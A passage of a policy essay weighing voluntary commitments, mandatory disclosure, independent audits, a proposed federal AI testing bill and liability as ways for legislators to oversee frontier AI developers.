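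Supporters of **voluntary commitments** can argue that companies understand the technology best and can change their practices faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The accord took one meeting to sign, and it includes Meta, which rejected the European code. SB 53 legally requires practices that the leading developers had first adopted voluntarily. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is when the promise matters most. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups told senators that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow".

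**Mandatory disclosure** suits legislators who do not yet know what a safe model requires. Detailed rules written now may be wrong and hard to change, but a serious accident may happen while legislators wait. Ziosi and colleagues argue that SB 53 helps with this problem by producing evidence for later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The main objection is that a compulsory report can be as one-sided as a voluntary one. It may also mislead readers more if they assume the state has checked it.

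That objection supports **mandatory audits**, because a developer with something to hide will not volunteer for one. Some developers agree in principle. OpenAI has asked Congress for national rules that include testing standards and independent assessments, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI would also benefit from one national rule instead of many state ones. The audits could still fail if there are too few qualified auditors who do not depend on the developers for work.

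Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme before release and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that broke the rules would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The programme's testers would not need an invitation from developers, whereas METR and the government's own testers mostly do now. But the department would become a valuable target for spies and would need many more AI specialists, and a slow review could delay harmless models. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

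**Liability** would require the least technical judgement from legislators. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to test them properly, whatever it writes in a system card. Lawsuits can also force companies to produce internal records. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) criticises SB 53 for dropping liability provisions after industry lobbying. New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue.

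Liability works badly for the largest risks. A company with $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident. Victims may also struggle to prove that a particular model caused their loss. A developer that fears lawsuits may stop admitting problems in its safety reports. In aviation, US law partly addresses this last problem by keeping federal accident investigators' reports out of lawsuits for damages. A legislature could protect prompt, honest incident reports in the same way while leaving victims free to prove their case with other evidence.

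A legislature can combine these approaches. Disclosure and audits depend on each other when legislators judge documents, because an auditor needs specific published claims to check, and legislators have more reason to believe a claim that an auditor may check.

Congress has not chosen among these rules. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that in September OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself. Mills (2026) reports in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that by late November Senator Mark Kelly wanted "independent examiners in these companies, now", and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until next year. A federal law could leave legislators with less information than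 they have today if it replaces the state laws with weaker duties.
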